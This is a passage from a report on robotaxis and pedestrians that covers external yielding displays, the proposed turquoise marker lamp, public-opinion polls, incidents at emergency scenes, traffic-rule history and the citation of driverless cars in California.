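| Attention to surroundings, car not yielding (0 to 10) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

The fixed display saved time, but people said they paid less attention to the traffic around them. The selective display saved more time and largely avoided this loss of attention. The attention findings are self-reported, but they fit Ye and colleagues' eye-tracking results.

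The selective display still came on in most trials. It came on in all 32 trials in which the car yielded, so its advantage there must have come from better timing. It also came on in 17 of the 32 trials in which the car did not yield. Sun and colleagues describe this as 40% fewer messages, although their counts imply 47%.

Showing the light less often may not prevent overtrust either. In the Leeds experiment, the light stayed off in a quarter of the trials in which the car yielded, but a third of participants still stepped into the road when the light wrongly signalled that the car would yield.

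### Displays that adapt, and other remedies

An adaptive display would adjust what it shows, who it is aimed at and when it comes on. It is harder to test than a fixed display because each person's reaction changes what the software does next. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual reality platform built to test such displays. Pedestrians and human drivers share a virtual street while the software responds to them in real time, and the platform records their movements, gaze and physical reactions. Researchers could use it to test whether a display meant for one pedestrian misleads another. The platform's published pedestrian results so far come from Sun and colleagues' experiment, so they do not independently confirm that experiment's findings.

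*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests that automated vehicles could also synchronise when they yield and what they display, and use wording such as "Cross with caution". If every car in both lanes yielded together, the conflict that misled people in the eye-tracking study would disappear. But rival companies would have to cooperate, and human-driven cars could not take part.

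Explaining displays helps too. *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) found that people understood and predicted an automated vehicle's behaviour more easily once they knew why its display showed what it did. A robotaxi company can explain its lights to passengers through its app, but not to the children and tourists who walk past.

### Common standards and the turquoise lamp

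If all automated vehicles used the same signals, people would at least have less to learn. A United Nations group on vehicle lighting has been discussing one such signal, a turquoise lamp that shows when a vehicle is driving itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, drafts from June 2026 would require these lamps at the front and rear, and on the sides of some vehicles. The lamps would come on automatically, and nobody could switch them by hand.

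GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a September proposal that the lamps shine steadily. The proposal's supporters argue that the lamps would improve social acceptance and help with traffic enforcement and the passage of emergency vehicles.

These were still proposals. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group had decided at its April 2026 session only to continue technical discussions, and it scheduled its next session for October. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an industry paper submitted in April did not support making the lamps compulsory and raised safety and security concerns, and that the drafts left open which vehicles would need the lamps and whether the lamps could go on the roof.

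The lamp would show that software is driving, but not whether the car is going to stop. Its turquoise could also be confused with the very similar cyan that many experimental displays use to show that a car is yielding. Someone who has learned that cyan means "yielding" might step out in front of a car whose lamp means only that software is driving. If the lamp never flashes, yielding signals could flash to set them apart, but people would have to know the difference.

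The lamp could also lead more people to take advantage of automated vehicles, if Millard-Ball is right that people do this only when they can recognise them. Waymo's cars are already easy to spot, so the lamp would change little for them. It would matter more for automated cars that look like ordinary ones.

Regulators are also working out how existing lighting rules apply to automated vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2025) lists a proposal to adapt the UN regulation on vehicle lights for automated vehicles. The US road safety regulator announced plans in September 2025 to clarify how its lighting standard applies to them, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA Adds Three Rulemakings That Will Impact Automated Vehicles* (2025). Neither step would create a common signal for yielding.

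### People who cannot see the signal

A standard light is no use to a blind pedestrian. Partially sighted people may notice that a light is on but be unable to read text or recognise a symbol. Colour is unreliable too, because some blue-greens look close to white or grey to people with common forms of colour blindness. Young children may be unable to read a displayed word.

American and European rules require electric cars to make an artificial noise at low speeds, and the noise changes as the car speeds up or slows down. This can help a blind pedestrian notice a car and judge what it is doing, but she cannot tell from it whether the car is waiting for her. Other traffic may also drown out the noise on a busy street.

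Speech could tell a pedestrian more, but the main experiments on misleading displays do not show how people would respond to a spoken message that was wrong or meant for someone else. Kaleefathullah and colleagues' simulator had no sound, and Ye and colleagues tested only written messages.

Overtrust could be more dangerous with speech than with lights. A sighted person who sees "Stopping" can check whether the car is slowing, but a blind person may have only the car's faint noise to go by. If two robotaxis are side by side and one announces that it has stopped, a blind person may not know which one spoke or whether the other is still moving.

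A spoken message, like a written one, should therefore describe only the car, and the car should give it only after it has stopped completely. The car would also have to stay still until a blind pedestrian had crossed or clearly decided not to, because she could not see it start to move. Researchers would need to test how blind and partially sighted people respond to such messages, including when a second car fails to stop.

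## Whether people accept automated vehicles on their streets

Asking people whether they would ride in a robotaxi doesn't reveal whether they accept robotaxis on their streets. For example, a blind woman may be glad to ride in one because no driver can refuse to take her guide dog. When she is walking, though, she has to listen for the motor and cannot tell whether the robotaxi is waiting for her to pass.

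Acceptance can differ between riders, people on foot or bicycles, residents, and public services such as fire crews. Riders choose the trip, pay for it and benefit from it, while pedestrians and cyclists encounter the cars without choosing to. Residents also live with cars that wait, circle or honk near their homes, and fire crews need every vehicle to get out of the way quickly. One person can belong to several of these groups and feel differently about the cars in each role.

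*Honking at Waymos* (Plocek, 2026) describes a Waymo that let its passengers out at the door of a Los Angeles restaurant, blocking traffic and delaying the drivers behind it. Plocek also cites a Streetsblog report that Waymo told campaigners it was "too high a bar" to expect its cars to respect bike lanes, because customers expect to get out there. If so, the same stops that are convenient for passengers annoy cyclists. Yet when Plocek cycles, he would rather share the road with an automated vehicle than with an aggressive driver in a big truck.

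### What the polls of 2026 measured

Some polls measure acceptance directly. YouGov asked Americans whether they would support allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town (*Driverless Cars*, 2026). It asked Londoners a similar question in a poll commissioned by London's city government, the GLA (*Autonomous Vehicles Polling*, 2026). *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a telephone poll conducted a month after Waymo started testing in the city.

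Two other polls used looser questions. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* reprints a San Francisco Chronicle article about a poll that let voters say they had mixed feelings. Clean Cities' *City dwellers committed to public transport, but ambivalent about robotaxis* (2026) covers nine European capitals and comes from a group that campaigns for public transport, walking and cycling.

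| Place and date | Sample | Subject of the question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1–5 May 2026 | 1,112 adult citizens | Allowing driverless taxis "to operate in your city or town" | 31% | 51% |
| London, 12–19 June 2026 | 1,053 adults | "The use of autonomous passenger vehicles in London", in principle | 29% | 42% |
| Toronto, 14–15 November 2026 | 1,000 residents | Paid rides with no human driver | 36% | 51% |
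| San Francisco, 2026 | 1,077 registered voters | Whether self-driving cars are a good thing | 42% | 18% |
| Nine European capitals, November 2025 | 8,418 adults | Support for automated vehicles | 37% | 35% |

Opponents outnumber supporters in the first three polls, though opinion is divided in each place. In Toronto, 64% supported tests with a human driver on board. The pollster also asked what should happen next, which showed differences that a yes-or-no question about robotaxis would mostly have hidden. Among respondents, 35% wanted more tests with a human driver but no public driverless rides, 30% wanted to try driverless rides in selected areas, and 11% wanted a permanent paid service. Only 18% wanted to end testing.

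San Francisco's 42% isn't directly comparable with London's 29%, though it makes the city look much friendlier to the cars. In San Francisco, 39% of voters had mixed feelings, and if asked directly whether to allow the cars, some of them might have said yes and others no.

In the national YouGov survey, 27% said they would feel safe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 65% in a city without them. At a crosswalk, 61% thought it would be safer to encounter a car driven by an average person, while 11% chose a driverless car. In Toronto, 45% thought driverless cars would make streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19% thought they would make them safer.

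Other polls are mostly about riding in automated vehicles. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). City & State's *Poll* (2026) reports that 32% of 500 New Yorkers were interested in taking a robotaxi. These polls don't measure whether people accept the vehicles on their streets, because someone who would never get into a robotaxi may still have no objection to the neighbours using one.

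On average, Americans report surprisingly similar levels of comfort with riding in automated vehicles and with meeting them on the street. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 25% said they would feel comfortable riding alone in an automated vehicle, and 22% said the same about walking or cycling near one. Most respondents had never ridden in one, and many had probably never met one on the street. They may have answered both questions from a single general impression of the technology, and may form separate opinions about riding and sharing the street as they gain experience.

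Polls released by interested parties need more careful reading. According to Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026), one poll found that almost two-thirds of Illinois voters opposed allowing any driverless vehicles on the state's roads. The number may be accurate, but the Teamsters, a union that represents drivers, and ABATE, a motorcyclists' group, have little reason to publish a poll that contradicts their position.

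### Does familiarity bring acceptance?

People who have ridden in robotaxis view them much more favorably than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to feel comfortable walking or cycling near the cars. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes the same link between experience and acceptance.

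Riders chose to ride, and people who are terrified of driverless cars don't book them, so riders would be more comfortable than average even if the trip had no effect on them. Riders are also younger, richer and better educated than other people, and all three traits are associated with more favourable views.

Riding in automated vehicles could also have changed national opinion only slightly so far, because few people have done it. About 7% of the adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey had ridden in one. Of these riders, 72% said they would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders. Even if riding caused the whole difference of 51 percentage points, it would have raised the national share who feel comfortable by less than four points.

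Comparing places avoids some of this self-selection, because people who live in a robotaxi city see the cars whether or not they want to. In 2024, when far fewer cities had robotaxis, the consumer research company JD Power (2024) measured confidence in riding in a fully automated vehicle at 76% among people who had ridden in a robotaxi, 34% among non-riders in cities that had them, and 20% among the general population without that experience. The non-riders in robotaxi cities are the most interesting group, because their experience of the cars came mostly from living near them.

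In a more recent Texas poll, reported in FOX 4's *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards*, 36% of people in Austin considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin has had robotaxis for longer, but it is also a young city with a large technology industry, and its residents might have been more favourable even before robotaxis arrived. Companies probably prefer to open in places like that, which would produce the same pattern even if familiarity had no effect. The poll's sponsor also campaigns for stricter rules.

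Seeing robotaxis regularly evidently doesn't convince everyone that they are safe. The University of Southern California's LABarometer survey (2026) covered 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May, when Waymo was already operating there. Only 9% rated automated vehicles safe from accidents or injuries, the lowest figure for any form of transport, though the 12% for ride-hailing with a human driver was not significantly different. Only 5% had used an automated service in the past year.

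The best record of how public support has changed over time comes from San Francisco. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares voters' answers to the same question about allowing driverless passenger services in the city. Support rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51% to 29%. The second poll had 802 respondents, who were interviewed by phone and online. GrowSF is an advocacy group that favours the vehicles, but it published the question and the method. The 23-point rise is too large to be sampling error.

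GrowSF lists familiarity and the cars' safety record as likely causes. But in 2023, San Franciscans were also judging Cruise, a rival company whose cars were involved in several well-known incidents and which had left the streets by 2025. Waymo's cars also got better at driving. The poll cannot show whether familiarity, Cruise's departure or Waymo's improvement made people more favourable. Because each round sampled different people, it also cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

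An older British example has the same weakness, but more severely. Of the 916 people whom Hulse and colleagues surveyed before the Greenwich trial, 43% had a positive attitude to automated vehicles on public roads and 46% were uncertain. Among the 65 different people surveyed during the trial, mostly pod passengers, 84% were positive and 11% uncertain. The more reliable finding is that at most 11% of the people surveyed before the trial were negative, so most of those who were not yet positive in 2018 were uncertain rather than opposed.

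No survey has followed the same people from before robotaxis arrive until long afterwards. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, calls for such a survey. London would be a good place for one, because pollsters could question the same Londoners every year as robotaxi services open, and put the same questions to people in a British city that has none. If only Londoners' views improved, familiarity would be a much more convincing explanation, though its effect could still be hard to separate from that of any improvement in the cars.

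On present evidence, familiarity probably makes people more accepting of automated vehicles, at least when the vehicles drive well. But some cities may not follow San Francisco. *London's robotaxi race has a consumer adoption problem*, by the market research company Kadence, warns against treating the London and San Francisco polls as a before-and-after comparison.

### Blocked streets and emergency scenes

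Londoners' most common worry, chosen by 48%, was whether the vehicles could respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. Disabled people and white people were more likely than other Londoners to choose it. Events in American cities give this concern a basis.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a June 2026 CNN investigation based on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos. CNN documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly got in the way of emergency crews, failed to yield to pedestrians, or drove into construction zones and flooded streets. City leaders in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March. San Francisco residents reported close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist sued Waymo, alleging brain and spinal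 injuries after she collided with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

Robotaxis also burden public services in more mundane ways. San Francisco officials told CNN that police often have to help with stalled robotaxis. Waymo's staff have also asked emergency services to check on passengers who would not get out, and responders sometimes found a drunk person asleep in the back seat. A taxi driver would normally wake the passenger. Waymo said it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

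Waymo also told CNN that such incidents make up a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the cars are constantly in trouble, and CNN's collection of incidents cannot show how often they occur. But the share of rides with an incident does not measure the effect on fire crews. If robotaxis blocked someone on one ride in 100,000, a company giving 500,000 rides a week would still block someone five times a week. A fire crew needs to know how many of its emergency calls robotaxis delay, and whether a human driver in the same place would have moved. Nobody seems to have published that figure.

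Many robotaxis can also fail at once, which ordinary drivers rarely do, and a typical week's incident count would not reflect this risk. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymos stopped in intersections where the traffic lights had gone out.

The power cut may help to explain the position of San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie welcomes autonomous vehicles to Market Street* shows that he had supported the company. By July 2026 he was warning the state that stalled cars could block ambulances and fire engines in a real emergency. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) quotes his demand to "prove it before you deploy it." Lurie seems to accept robotaxis in normal conditions but not to trust them in a disaster, a distinction that a poll offering only support or opposition would miss.

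### Noise, cameras, jobs and consent

Residents have complained about noise from automated vehicles, a concern pollsters have mostly ignored. Waymo's cars honk at one another to avoid low-speed collisions. In 2024 the honking woke people living near a San Francisco car park where the cars waited between rides, and Waymo changed the software. Their complaint was unrelated to how the cars treated other road users. The London poll did not list noise as a possible concern, so respondents could have raised it only under "other".

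Automated vehicles use cameras to drive, so their surveillance affects everyone they pass. The recordings can also be useful to others. In 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo while investigating a hit-and-run by a human driver. Many residents would be glad the footage existed, but pedestrians cannot opt out of being filmed and may not want a private company to hold a record of their movements.

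Only 17% of Londoners trusted robotaxi companies with their personal data, but just 7% picked privacy as one of their three main concerns. People can distrust a company with their data and still worry more about being run over. In the national YouGov survey, 26% thought a driverless taxi offered more privacy than one with a human driver, and 15% thought it offered less. That question was about passengers, and people who like riding without a driver may still dislike the car's cameras when they are walking past.

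People mention job losses more often. Among YouGov's American respondents, 59% named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. In San Diego, the United Taxi Workers have warned that robotaxis threaten drivers' livelihoods, according to Hatlestad. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people fear job losses most, although only a quarter of Londoners chose them in the June poll.

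Better software doesn't answer taxi drivers' objection that automated vehicles threaten their jobs, and may strengthen it. A robotaxi that drives perfectly is more likely to replace a taxi driver than one that keeps stalling. Improvements that win over cyclists could therefore increase opposition among taxi drivers and their unions.

Some people object more to how automated vehicles were introduced than to the vehicles themselves. San Diego's transit board voted to oppose Waymo's expansion without local oversight, and Hatlestad wants cities to have a say over the vehicles on their streets. She also complains that Waymo redacts much of what it reports to the state, including how long its cars block traffic. Residents then have to judge the service partly from viral videos, which are unlikely to give them a balanced view.

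About three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. That statement is easy to agree with, and it doesn't mention who would pay for the consultation or what happens if the community says no. But riders agreed as much as non-riders did. Getting used to the cars made people trust them more, but no less interested in controlling them, so a company should not expect the demand for local consent to fade as its service grows.

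### What riders gain, and the crash record

The benefits Americans named most often in the YouGov survey were no expectation of a tip (45%), availability at all hours (40%) and not having to talk to anyone (34%). These are perceived advantages of riding rather than safety benefits, and most respondents had never ridden in an automated vehicle.

The absence of a driver can make ride-hailing feel safer to women. In Los Angeles County, 21% of women considered driverless ride-hailing safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for services with a driver. Men rated the two about the same. The same residents rated automated vehicles worst for accidents but among the best for personal safety. A woman could reasonably feel safe riding home in a Waymo at night and still be wary of one when crossing the street.

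Driverless taxis benefit some disabled passengers more than others. Blind people in the United States have long complained that ride-hailing drivers refuse guide dogs, and blind riders have welcomed cars with no driver to refuse them. In the YouGov survey, 25% of people saw less discrimination as an advantage of driverless taxis. But 49% named the lack of human help as a disadvantage, and passengers who need someone to fold a wheelchair or guide them to the right door may be worse off. Polls rarely include enough disabled people to show whether the gains outweigh the losses.

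Safety is the main benefit of automated vehicles to people outside them, since Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers. Most Americans do not believe this or have not heard it. YouGov found that 34% expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, 21% expected a decrease, and 29% were unsure.

This gap is partly a failure of communication, but people also have reasons to hesitate. The pollster asked about "driverless cars" in general, while the best crash record belongs to one company. Around 80% of respondents in the Texas poll were concerned about the safety of Tesla's service. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, told the Chronicle that robotaxis could also cause crashes indirectly by adding traffic, because they drive around empty part of the time. According to Hatlestad, Waymo's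 cars were empty for nearly half of their mileage in California over 18 months.

Safety seems to persuade people, at least in San Francisco. When GrowSF's pollster asked supporters of automated vehicles to explain their view in their own words, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, and another 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. The crash record is a very good argument for a pedestrian who mainly fears being hit, but it doesn't address a taxi driver's fear of losing her job.

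### Cones, honking and arson

A few people go beyond complaining and disable or destroy the vehicles. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown smashed a Waymo and set it on fire during Lunar New Year celebrations. People burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids.

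No public count shows how often people damage robotaxis, or whether they damage them more often than other parked or waiting cars. Videos of burning robotaxis spread widely, but a few such cases among millions of rides suggest that serious attacks are rare. Minor vandalism could be much more common, since only the company running the cars would know about most of it.

The motives seem to differ between cases. The cones were a clever protest against the vehicles themselves, because they exploited the cars' caution and did no lasting damage. The Los Angeles fires are harder to interpret as opposition to automated driving. The protesters were angry about immigration raids, and the Waymos were nearby, expensive, covered in cameras and owned by a very large company. They also had no driver who might get hurt or fight back, which probably made them easier to attack than a taxi. The Chinatown crowd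 may have had no political purpose.

People may also join organised protests for different reasons. In November 2025, a member of San Francisco's governing board held a rally against automated vehicles after a Waymo had killed a popular shop cat. According to GrowSF, which was hostile to the event, the Teamsters backed it. Some people at such a rally may be grieving for the cat, while others may be defending drivers' jobs. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, told the Chronicle that progressives may also oppose the cars because they mistrust corporations in general or dislike AI. In that poll, progressives were the only political group described as leaning against the cars, with 30% negative and 25% positive, while moderates favoured them by 54% to 10%.

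Plocek defends honking, a much milder protest. When the driver behind the stopped Waymo honked, a diner mocked him because nobody was at the wheel to hear it. Plocek sided with the driver, arguing that the car could register the sound and that people at the company decide how it behaves. It is unclear whether anyone at Waymo would ever learn of that honk, but counting honks could help a company find out where its cars annoy people.

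Honking and arson are poor guides to what most residents think. Support in San Francisco rose by 23 points between GrowSF's two polls, even though the Chinatown fire happened in that period. Vandalism shows how angry a few people are, or how easy a target the car was. More people dislike the cars but walk round them, and only surveys record their opinion.

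## Traffic rules, street design and the cost of delay

To change how robotaxis drive, somebody has to change the software, the traffic rules or the street. Residents who dislike how the cars behave can honk at them or complain in opinion polls, but neither changes the cars' driving.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

In *Code, Culture, and Concrete*, Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) sort the rules of the road into four layers: what drivers can do (physics), must do (law), should do (official advice) and tend to do (social norms). Britain's Highway Code, the government's rulebook for road users, covers the law and the official advice. Breaking a "must" rule in the Code is an offence. Ignoring a "should" rule is not in itself an offence, but a court may count it against the driver.

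Social norms can contradict the Highway Code's advice. Under Rule 110, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, but British drivers often flash to invite someone to go first, and sometimes to make a slower driver move over. An automated vehicle that followed the Code literally would ignore the invitation and wait, while one that had learned from British drivers would go, occasionally when the other driver meant it to wait.

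Norms can also turn into rules. Drivers' conventions about which side to pass on became law, and engineers later designed junctions around them. In the foreword to the first Highway Code, in 1931, the transport minister called it "a code of good manners". But motorists had a large say in what counted as good manners. The Code's architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club and wanted more control over how pedestrians crossed the road.

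Engineers find this looseness frustrating. One computer scientist at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues that people often work out who is liable only after a crash, and that he needed to know beforehand. In 2019, researchers writing with a developer called for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete, machine-readable set of rules and conventions. It would specify, for example, when a vehicle may cross the centre line to pass an obstruction or drive through broken traffic lights.

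Tennant and colleagues worry that such a code would make today's flexible rules rigid and uniform. Since 2022, for example, the Highway Code has said that drivers turning into a side road should give way to people waiting to cross it. A human driver can usually see that two people on the corner are only chatting. Software can estimate how likely this is, but its engineers have to decide how high that probability must be before the car drives on. Their decision would then apply at every corner in the country, and pedestrians would have no say in it.

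Stricter rules would also have advantages. An automated vehicle could keep an exact minimum distance from every cyclist it passes, which police can rarely enforce on human drivers. Tennant and colleagues cite studies in which drivers yielded less often to pedestrians from some racial groups, and drivers of expensive cars yielded less in general. A vehicle that treated everyone alike would improve on those norms.

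*Ethics of automated vehicles* uses the examples of speeding and mounting the pavement to argue that current traffic rules do not suit automated vehicles, but that writing special rules for them would also be wrong. It proposes that engineers instead give the software ethical goals to weigh, so that it could break a rule when this reduced the risk to people. This would suit a car that has to mount the kerb to let an ambulance through. But someone would still have to decide how much a pedestrian's safety or delay counts against a passenger's, and the public would find these weights harder to inspect than a written rule.

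### How American pedestrians lost the street

Authorities have rewritten street rules for a new kind of vehicle before. According to Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), most people in American cities around 1910 regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. People crossed where they liked and children played in the road. As Norton put it in an article on History News Network, it was "drivers' job to avoid you, not your job to avoid them".

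Courts mostly agreed. An Illinois judge struck down a city's rule that pedestrians had to cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A safety expert complained in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt. States also set low speed limits for cities, with a median of 10 mph in 1906, but police could hardly enforce them.

More than 210,000 Americans probably died in traffic between 1920 and 1929, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Some residents wanted every car to have a governor, a device that caps its speed. In a 1926 survey, 318 of the 479 police chiefs who took a side were in favour.

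Carmakers, dealers and motoring clubs saw this as a serious threat, because speed was much of the reason to buy a car. They promoted the word "jaywalker", an obscure Midwestern insult, to suggest that pedestrians were the ones misusing the street. In 1912, Kansas City had become the first American city to arrest jaywalkers, and a Los Angeles traffic ordinance later became a template for the rest of the country, according to articles listed in Bunk's *Peter Norton*. By 1930, Norton writes, most people accepted, some grudgingly, that streets were mainly for motor vehicles.

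Pedestrians already kept out of the way of cars for fear of being killed before new rules and the new word "jaywalking" made this seem proper. A robotaxi that reliably stops does not frighten people in the same way, so companies that wanted pedestrians out of the road would have to rely on laws and barriers much more than early motorists did.

Tennant and colleagues already see signs of such demands. Some enthusiasts for automated vehicles have argued that pedestrians should behave more predictably, or even carry radio tags that sensors can detect. A car that relied on tags would be most dangerous to people who weren't carrying one. The engineer who wanted clear rules in advance also thought that the law should follow his company's rules if they were good. Even if they were, this would let a company write traffic law for people who had never bought its product.

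### Three futures for city streets

Either automated vehicles adapt to the street, or the street and its users adapt to them. In 2016, Millard-Ball argued that automated vehicles cannot win a game of chicken and, on that basis, described three possible outcomes.

In one possible future, pedestrians cross wherever they like, cyclists ride in the middle of the lane, and automated vehicles move slowly through the town centre or drop passengers at its edge. In another, cities protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing pavements and punishing jaywalkers. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* adds that pedestrians who broke the rules would then bear most of the liability for collisions. In a third, people keep driving themselves. Pedestrians still fear human drivers, so driving across town is faster than riding in an automated vehicle, and some travellers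 would rather save time than read or watch films on the way.

Events so far count most clearly against the future of fences and fines. California stopped fining people for most jaywalking in January 2023 (New York Times, *Soon, Jaywalking Will No Longer Be a Crime in CA*, 2022), and New York City repealed its jaywalking law in 2025 (New York City Council, *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*). Unfair enforcement was one of the reformers' main complaints, and Santos, Lutzker and Griswold (2026) found demographic disparities in whom Californian police stopped for jaywalking. Robotaxis had little to do with these changes, and lawmakers could change their minds if pedestrians began to bring robotaxis to a standstill.

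There is little sign yet that slower rides put passengers off. Waymo's trips in California grew by an average of 15% a month from August 2023 to December 2025. But many of Waymo's passengers might otherwise have taken a taxi, so the growth does not show that people would give up driving their own cars for a slower ride.

It is also too early to say that pedestrians are taking over the streets. Millard-Ball's argument applies best where most vehicles are automated, and human drivers still dominate traffic in every large American city. Waymo has meanwhile made its cars more assertive, a response that fits none of Millard-Ball's three futures. If this works, the cars could keep moving without fences or giving up the street. Millard-Ball himself expected that none of the three might fully prevail, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets*.

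### Who pays for five seconds

Much of the argument about yielding is about time. If a robotaxi yields to 12 pedestrians in turn along a street, losing 5 seconds and saving the pedestrian 5 seconds each time, the pedestrians save 60 person-seconds in total. Each passenger loses 60 seconds, so the total time lost depends on how many people are in the car.

| People in the robotaxi | Walkers save | Passengers lose | Overall |
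|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 person-seconds | 0 | 60 saved |
| One | 60 person-seconds | 60 person-seconds | Even |
| Two | 60 person-seconds | 120 person-seconds | 60 lost |

Robotaxis often drive empty. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California's transport regulator for its first 29 months of commercial service. Since mid-2025, about 43–45% of the miles have been driven without passengers. Trips carried 1.4 passengers on average, so a Waymo on the road has about 0.8 people in it on average. Yielding to the 12 walkers would delay those people by about 47 person-seconds, which is less than the time the walkers would save.

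However, delaying an empty car may also delay someone waiting to be picked up. Matthew Raifman of UC Berkeley found that two-thirds of Waymo's empty miles came from cars not yet assigned a ride, according to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*. The other third, about 15% of all miles, came from cars driving to a customer. If 1.4 people are waiting for each of those cars, the total delay rises to about 59 person-seconds, almost exactly the time the walkers save.

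This near tie depends on the assumption that yielding delays the car by exactly as much time as it saves the walker, which often isn't true. If the 12 people cross together, the car might stop once and lose 10 seconds, while the walkers still save 60. If the next traffic light is red anyway, the passengers may lose no time.

Delay to the traffic behind a robotaxi can matter more than delay to the people inside it. If a bus carrying 40 people waits behind the robotaxi for 5 seconds, they lose 200 person-seconds in total, over three times as much as all the pedestrians save. It therefore makes sense to gather pedestrians at frequent crossings with short waits on a busy bus route, but there is little reason to make them wait on a quiet side street with nobody behind the car.

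The sum also leaves out safety. A car that presses on to save its passenger 5 seconds may frighten or injure someone, and even a tiny chance of serious injury outweighs a few seconds saved. Where the law gives pedestrians priority at a crossing, the car has to yield regardless of the sum.

Whether everyone's time should count equally is also debatable. Planners often value time by what people earn or would pay to save it. Robotaxi riders tend to be richer than average, so this method would favour them over pedestrians waiting to cross. There is a case for giving pedestrians' time more weight instead, because they may be standing in the rain while passengers sit in a dry seat with a phone. Counting everyone's time equally is at least simple, and it gives no one priority for being rich.

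An empty car with no customer waiting has the least reason to go first. A company could program such cars to yield more readily, which would not delay any passengers as long as the cars did not hold up traffic behind them.

Empty cars cause delay just by being on the road. The share of Waymo's mileage driven empty is close to that of ordinary ride-hailing. This disappointed the transport writer David Zipper, who said in Streetsblog California's *Why, Robot* (2026) that industry insiders had assured him it would fall to very low levels. Abdelhalim explained in the same article that robotaxis have to spread out across the city from depots, while human drivers start from their own homes. Waymo has cut its empty driving per trip from about 5.1 miles to 2.8, but its total empty mileage has grown because it makes so many more trips.

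Empty miles reduce the safety benefit of Waymo's cars but do not cancel it, although Zipper also thought they seemed to counteract the companies' safety claims. If 56% of miles carry a passenger, a car drives about 1.8 miles for every mile with a passenger. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would still have about 68% fewer for every mile with a passenger, even compared with private cars that never drive empty.

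### Who can tell a robotaxi how to drive

In the United States, a robotaxi company decides most of how its vehicles behave, because it writes the software. Public authorities are mostly limited to punishing or restricting behaviour they dislike. The federal road safety regulator oversees recalls of unsafe software, states grant permits, and cities control the kerb and can issue parking tickets.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. The fines totaled $957,008, or about $52,000 a month. Waymo was making over a million trips a month in California by September 2025, so the fines cost it roughly five cents a trip. It received almost as many tickets in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. The fleet was growing, so the cars may not have been parking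 any worse, but the fines evidently did not stop the illegal parking.

Moving violations were harder to punish. The police who stopped a Waymo in San Bruno, for example, had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, Californian officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the department, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car might injure someone.

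The notice carries no fixed penalty. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence, whereas it was unclear what would follow a notice. It also notes that police do not have to send the department a copy, so the department depends on the company to submit evidence against itself. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit if the failure is discovered.

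The department said it would investigate each notice and could restrict, suspend or revoke a permit if the company could not fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated-vehicle safety, doubts that fines would add much, and San Francisco's parking tickets are evidence for his view. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, he said that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that what matters is what happens next.

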